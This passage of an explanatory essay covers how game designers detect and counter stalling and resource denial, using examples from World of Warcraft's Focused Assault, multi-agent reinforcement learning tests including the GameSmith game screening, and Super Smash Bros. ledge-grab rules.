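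Choosing the circle's final position at random would make it harder to guard, just as moving an apple does, but chance would decide more matches. Suppose the stronger player wins 70% of ordinary fights. If the closing circle turns a quarter of matches into a coin toss, the stronger player wins 65% overall. Learning agents would also receive more rewards that had little to do with how they played, as they do when a Pommerman opponent blows itself up.

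A designer can remove the safe ground entirely. *The Kill Boundary* describes a programming contest in which the safe zone covers the whole board for the first 25 turns. The zone's radius then shrinks by five units per turn until nothing is left, and anyone outside it takes 20 damage per turn.

Nobody can wait forever under this rule, but a healthier player still has a reason to stall. Once the zone is gone, a player with 60 health survives for three turns and a player with 40 for only two. The healthier player can therefore outlast the other by staying out of reach, so the weaker one has to attack before its health runs out.

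### Making a flag carrier easier to kill

In Warsong Gulch, a contest in the online game World of Warcraft, a team can score only while its own flag is at its base, as in the Capture the Flag game described earlier. When each team holds the other's flag, neither can score until one kills the enemy carrier. Each team can keep its carrier at base, surrounded by defenders and healers, and sending players to attack leaves that carrier less protected.

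Blizzard, which makes the game, responded with Focused Assault, an effect that makes both carriers take more damage the longer the standoff lasts. In February 2014 the company changed the effect to begin one minute after both flags had left their bases, instead of three, and gain one "stack" every minute after that. It did so because matches in Warsong Gulch and a similar contest, Twin Peaks, tended to take longer than others, according to the announcement reprinted in Engadget's *Changes to Honor earned in certain Battlegrounds* (2014). Blizzard's *5.4.7 Hotfixes* confirms the new starting time.

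The size of each stack has varied. The fan site World of Moudi reproduces the notes for a later version, patch 9.0.5, in which each stack increases the damage a carrier takes by 10% and reduces the healing it receives by 5%. If attackers normally deal damage at a rate *D* and healers restore health at a rate *H*, a carrier with *n* stacks starts losing health when

*D*(1 + 0.1*n*) > *H*(1 − 0.05*n*).

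A team that can heal twice as fast as its opponents deal damage can just keep its flag carrier alive at five stacks, but starts to lose the carrier at six. On the 2014 schedule, the sixth stack arrives six minutes after both teams have taken a flag. With the old three-minute start, it would have arrived after eight minutes. If the stacks kept accumulating, healing would have no effect at twenty, so even a very large group of healers couldn't save a carrier under attack.

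In the waiting game, Focused Assault raises *p*, the chance that a lone attack succeeds, but a carrier that nobody attacks loses nothing, however many stacks it has. If *p* starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.04 with each stack, it reaches 0.54 at the sixth, and attacking becomes the better choice for both teams. Neither has much reason to wait for a seventh stack, because the other would attack first.

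In rated matches, Blizzard meant "tanks", characters built to survive heavy attacks, to take 50% more damage while carrying the flag, and everyone else to take 20% more. Engadget's *Focused Assault* page reports that a bug had given tanks the lower figure, and that Blizzard planned similar penalties for players carrying orbs or carts in two other contests. If an attack ordinarily did 0.5 units of damage to a tank and 1 unit to another character, it would do 0.75 and 1.2 units when they carried the flag. Teams would still prefer a tank, but less strongly than before.

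Blizzard has also used a flat penalty. GosuGamers' *March 1 Hotfix* describes an earlier change that made carriers in rated matches take 25% more damage from the moment they picked up the flag, on top of the growing effect. For the team with twice as much healing, this would lower the breaking point from six stacks to four, if the percentages are added together. The flat penalty alone would never end that team's standoff, because the healers could still keep up with the damage.

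The effect of the 2014 change on standoffs is unknown because Blizzard gave no match lengths from before and after it. The company kept the rule, and its *Cataclysm Classic Hotfixes* (2024) fixed a bug that could misalign Focused Assault and a related effect, Brutal Assault, in Warsong Gulch and Twin Peaks.

Other rewards in a game can work against the penalty. Along with the earlier start, Blizzard introduced a bonus of 18 honor points, a currency players earn by fighting one another, for each capture the winning team prevented. A team that won 3–0 received 54 extra points, and a team that won 3–2 received 18. A team can prevent captures by holding the enemy flag, so the bonus gave a team that was ahead a new reason to do what Focused Assault discourages.

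Pressure to finish quickly can also lead players to give up. In a different version of the game, Blizzard raised the reward for losing in Warsong Gulch from one "Mark of Honor" to two. If a team can lose on purpose in 10 minutes, while a win takes 20 minutes and earns three marks, losing brings 12 marks an hour and winning brings nine. Blizzard returned the reward to one mark because the higher reward had given players too much reason to lose quickly and start another match (*Season of Discovery Hotfixes*, 2024).

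## How can a designer tell whether a fix has worked?

Blizzard didn't publish match lengths for its change to Focused Assault, and match lengths alone wouldn't have shown whether the change worked. A game can get shorter because the players fight sooner, because the losing side gives up, or because one side now wins without a fight.

### What to measure

| Measurement | What it picks up | What it can miss |
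|---|---|---|
| Share of games that time out or end in a draw | Contests that nobody decides | A guard that wins every game |
| Game length | Delay | Closing walls and time limits shorten games whatever the players want |
| Rate of passing | Players that do nothing | Players that keep busy without getting anywhere |
| Time spent beside the resource | Guarding and camping | A guard in a distant doorway, or a locked ramp with nobody near it |
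| Inequality in who uses the resource | Exclusion | Agents that take turns shutting each other out |

An average game length can hide an increase in standoffs. Suppose that out of 100 games, 90 last 100 steps each and 10 are standoffs that run to the 1,000-step limit, for an average of 190 steps. A rule change then halves the length of the ordinary games but raises the number of standoffs to 14. The average falls to 183, which looks like a small improvement.

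Counting passes detects stalling only if players stall by passing. DeepNash, the Stratego agent, stalled by making threats instead. Counting irreversible events, such as captures per 100 moves, would have shown how little the game was progressing.

An agent that stays near a resource may or may not be keeping a rival away. To find out, the designer can replace it with an agent that harvests but never fires or blocks. If the rival's harvest then rises from 5 apples to 50, the original agent was keeping it away. If the harvest stays at 5, the rival is probably bad at picking apples.

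A common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient. For *n* agents that collect *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, it is

*G* = Σ|*x*_*i* − *x*_*j*| / (2*n* Σ*x*_*i*),

where the upper sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. It is 0 when all collect the same amount and (*n* − 1)/*n* when one agent collects everything, so its maximum for two agents is 0.5. If two agents each shut the other out in half their games, their totals are equal and *G* is 0. The designer should therefore calculate it for each game and then take the average. It also says nothing about the size of the harvest, and agents that strip every patch bare can be perfectly equal.

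### A fix that only looks successful

Suppose two players face each other across an apple tree that bears one apple every five steps. The first to pick ten apples wins, and the game is a draw if neither has won after 200 steps. A player at the tree is an easy target for the other's beam, so both usually stay away from it. To encourage them to approach, the designer makes players immune to the beam while they stand at the tree.

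| In 100 games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Draws | 80 | 0 |
| Wins for West | 10 | 100 |
| Wins for East | 10 | 0 |
| Average length in steps | 180 | 50 |
| Loser's apples when someone wins | 6 | 0 |

The draws have gone and the games are much shorter, but West now wins every time. It starts one step nearer the tree, gets there first, and stays until it has won.

A designer who trains one policy against itself could easily miss this, because the policy wins as many games as it loses. Recording wins by starting position would reveal the problem here. It would not if both players started equally far from the tree and chance decided who reached it first, because each side would then win half the games. The loser would still end with no apples, and the Gini coefficient in decided games would still have risen from 0.125 to 0.5.

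### Testing a rule change

The designer should change one rule at a time, unlike the Axis & Allies project, which introduced seven measures at once. It also helps to keep training another group under the old rule for just as long, because agents may change their behaviour with more practice anyway.

A designer can start with a quick check of whether the new rule does anything. Li and colleagues replay the same random actions, with the same random seed, in a game with and without a rule change and count how often the result differs. Across their collection, the result differed in 2% to 100% of games, with a median of 63%. If the figure is near zero, the rule probably seldom applies. Even a high figure doesn't show how players will respond to the rule, because the actions are the same in both versions.

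Testing old policies under the new rule has the same weakness. In the example above, both old policies have learned to avoid the tree, so making it safe would change little. The designer would see about 80 draws again and might discard the rule as useless without discovering that it creates a monopoly.

Old policies can also make a bad rule look good. Suppose the designer penalizes any player that lingers within two squares of the tree. The old guard keeps standing there and loses points. A guard that trains under the new rule may learn to stand three squares away, where its beam still covers the tree.

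Agents therefore need to train again under the new rule, some from scratch and some from the old policy. If the new agents fight but those that started from the old policy keep stalling, the rule has probably fixed the incentive, and the older agents still stall because they never try anything else. Adding random exploration may then be enough. If the older agents start to fight but the new ones stall, the new ones may be attacking too badly to learn that attacking can increase their reward. If both groups stall, they probably still have an incentive to wait.

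The designer also has to continue training past the first improvement. In hide-and-seek, new strategies appeared after hundreds of millions of games, and the Axis & Allies program began stalling again within a few generations.

#### An opponent that only wants to deny

Ordinary training may not find every way to abuse a new rule, so the designer can search for abuses deliberately, for example by freezing the trained policy and training a new opponent against it. To look for resource denial, the designer gives this opponent no reward for its own apples and deducts a point for each apple the frozen policy picks. To look for stalling, the designer could instead reward the opponent for every step that passes without a decision.

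Suppose two ordinary agents playing together collect 20 apples each. Against the denier, an ordinary agent collects 2 and the denier collects 5. An agent rewarded only for the apples it collects has no reason to copy the denier, because it would collect 15 fewer. But if the agent with more apples wins, the denier beats the ordinary agent 5–2, so ordinary agents could eventually learn to copy the denier.

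The frozen policy may have a weakness that it could correct with practice, so the designer should let it train against the denier. If it gets back to 15 apples, the problem was mostly in its earlier policy. If it still gets 2 after long training, the rules probably make denial too easy. A denier's failure is weaker evidence, because the denier may not have trained for long enough or in the right way.

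#### Finding where behaviour flips

Testing only one setting of a rule can mislead. At the original apple tree, shooting the rival stops being worthwhile when the removal time falls to ten steps. A designer who cut it from 25 steps to 15 would still see the guard shoot, and might conclude that removal time doesn't matter. Trying 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps would show where the behaviour changes.

The location of that point also shows how much players can improve before a fix stops working. In the waiting game, a draw value of −0.5 produces some attacks when the defender's edge is 0.4. If both sides get better at defending and the edge rises to 0.6, they stop attacking again. A designer who knew the threshold was so close might choose a heavier penalty or make attacks easier.

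### How GameSmith screens its games

In GameSmith, a language model writes most of the games that other language models train on, so Li and colleagues need an automatic way to reject games that stall. Two simple bots, each trying to maximise its own score, play each game 40 times. At least 25% of those plays must have a winner. In trading games, the bots must also complete an average of at least one trade every two plays.

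The researchers added this test after a faulty trading game passed their earlier checks. Every trade on offer made at least one side worse off, so bots that played to improve their scores never traded, and every game ended in a draw. Players that chose their moves at random could not reveal the problem because they traded regardless of incentives.

The test rejected one of 33 games. In that game, the bots averaged 0.23 trades and only 20% of playthroughs had a winner. The researchers also deliberately added two versions of the same kind of fault to a working trading game, and the test detected both.

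A threshold of 25% is low, since a game can pass even if three out of four plays end in a draw. The bots also follow fixed rules, so testing with them can't show whether players will learn to stall. Another check uses random play to exclude games in which the first player wins less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. It removed one game in which the first player won 5.4% of the time. This check would have exposed West's monopoly at the tree if it had been applied to trained players.

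Li and colleagues also recorded draws during self-play, comparing their own collection of games with three from earlier research: tic-tac-toe, a very small poker game and a simple negotiation game. The table gives the share of draws in the first 20 and last 20 of 200 training steps.

| Model | Three earlier games | GameSmith collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.1% → 25.0% | 7.4% → 5.3% |
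| Qwen3-8B-Base | 9.5% → 30.7% | 4.3% → 14.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 12.7% → 29.4% | 3.6% → 11.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 9.9% → 30.7% | 2.7% → 11.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the breadth of their collection. The two columns also differ in the training algorithm, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the draw rate still ended at only 11–15% when the researchers used the older algorithm on their own collection. However, draws in the GameSmith games rose to more than three times their starting rate for three of the four models.

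Draws can become more common because agents are stalling or because they are playing better. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, always draw. A designer can distinguish skill from stalling by testing the trained policy against weaker opponents. A skilled policy will beat many of them, while one that only waits will tend to draw.

### Searching for behaviours nobody expected

These tests check for forms of stalling and denial that the designer already has in mind. Terry's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (University of Maryland, 2023), proposes a systematic search for all the good strategies that groups of agents can learn in a given system. A simple version, which uses deep reinforcement learning, found more than a hundred emergent behaviours in 12 multi-agent systems, most of them unknown to the people who had built the systems.

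The thesis also matches behaviours to the training settings (hyperparameters) under which they appeared. For the game Pistonball, it lists behaviours separately for two learning algorithms. A fix that seems to work with one algorithm and group of settings may therefore need testing with others.

Terry suggests that such searches could help show how to change a system to prevent a particular behaviour, though the search does not itself choose a better rule. A designer could run the search before and after a rule change, then compare the two lists to see whether guarding has disappeared and what has replaced it.

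The absence of a behaviour from the second list would not prove that the new rule prevents it. If guarding appears in a fraction *p* of training runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A test of ten runs has about a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 26% of runs. With 100 runs, the chance is about the same for a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs.

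### How players got round the ledge rules in Super Smash Bros.

People also find new ways to stall when a rule blocks the old one, as competitive Super Smash Bros. players have done for years. Players try to knock each other off a floating stage, and a player who grabs its edge is briefly invulnerable. In *Brawl*, the third game in the series, a player with a lead could stay safe until time ran out by planking, the repeated edge-hanging described earlier. SmashWiki's *Planking* traces the tactic's name to a player called Plank and describes the character Meta Knight as its most notorious user.

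Tournaments responded by limiting edge grabs, which the game counts and displays after each match. If time runs out, a player who exceeded the limit loses regardless of lives left, unless both players exceeded it. According to the forum thread *Should planking (i.e. ledgestalling) be banned*, the rule came from Japan and allowed 70 grabs in a ten-minute game.

Later limits were mostly lower. The tournament described in SmashWiki's *Apex 2012* allowed 50 grabs in eight minutes, but only 35 for Meta Knight. Smashboards' *Brawl Ruleset*, published in 2014, allowed everyone 35. start.gg's *Brawl Singles*, an event page that reproduces the rules of the Supernova 2025 tournament, gives a limit of 35, or 20 for Meta Knight.

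#### Late planking and trips under the stage

The ledge grab limit stopped Meta Knight from taking an early lead and spending the rest of the match at the edge. The tournament player Overswarm explains in the post *The Source, Evolution, and Consequences of the Ledge Grab Rule* that this tactic had been particularly hard on Falco, a character who fights badly at the edge. Matches between the two became more even under the limit.

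Players then saved their grabs for the end of the match. Overswarm reports stalling for the last five minutes at a tournament with a limit of 40 grabs, without reaching the limit. That is nearly eight seconds per grab. At that pace, even 20 grabs would cover about two and a half minutes.

The limit on edge grabs also created a new way to win. Overswarm repeatedly forced opponents back to the edge and won a few matches by showing that they had exceeded the limit. Another player replied that nobody could force an evenly matched opponent to grab the edge more than 40 times. Overswarm answered that many tournaments had limits below 25. A lower limit leaves less time for planking but makes it easier to force an opponent over the limit.

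Others stalled without touching the edge. A player known as Mew2King took the lead and then had Meta Knight glide back and forth under the stage, which kept his edge-grab count very low. Players call this scrooging. The 2025 rules forbid a second trip under the stage unless the player has first landed on the main stage or taken damage.

Overswarm opposed the limit and gave no figures for timeouts before and after it. The post is good evidence that players found ways round the rule, but it doesn't show how common those workarounds were.

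#### Banning a character or changing the measure

Some organisers banned Meta Knight altogether. SuperCombo Wiki's *The Unity Ruleset* (2012) reproduces rules that did so but kept a limit of 50 ledge grabs for every other character. A tournament called WHOBO 3 suggested that other characters needed a limit too. It limited only Meta Knight's grabs, and a player named Will beat Rich Brown by planking with another character, in a pairing that normally favoured Brown. According to SmashWiki, some players thought Brown had failed to counter the tactic, but support for a general limit grew.

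Tournaments in Japan and Mexico also tried a different rule, under which the player who had spent longer in the air lost if time ran out. This covered some kinds of stalling that involve no edge grabs, but SmashWiki's *Tournament rulesets (SSBB)* reports that the rule was heavily criticised elsewhere. It favoured characters who fight on the ground, and a player who had clearly fought better could lose even when nobody had been planking.

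#### When the game itself enforces the limit

The developers made planking much harder in the next two games. In *Super Smash Bros. 4*, a player who grabs the edge again before landing or taking a hit gets no protection. *Ultimate* also allows only six grabs before the player must land, though a hit resets the count. Unlike the tournament limits, these restrictions apply throughout the match, so players can't ignore them until the last few minutes.

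A character called Steve later got around them by building. He can place a block beside the stage and stand on it, which restores his protection at the edge. From there he can also mine the side of the stage for materials and make better tools while he stalls. Supernova 2025 banned a version of this in which Steve puts a block under the edge and stays there.

The same tournament's limit on repeated special moves applies to every character. Officials enforce it by checking replays after the match to avoid interrupting play.

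Organisers of *Melee*, the second game in the series, have also had to deal with more than edge grabs, because the character Jigglypuff can stay in the air by repeating a move called Pound. start.gg's *Event Rules* limits players to 40 edge grabs and 20 seconds of Pound stalling. A Pound stall ends only when the player lands, hits the opponent or takes a hit. Grabbing the edge doesn't count as landing, so a player can't use it to reset the 20-second limit.

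BoBC's *Official Rulebook* for the tournament Battle of BC 7 sets a limit of 45 edge grabs in *Melee* and adds a general ban on excessive delay. Organisers can use the general ban against tactics that nobody has thought of yet, but players have to guess how much delay an official will tolerate.
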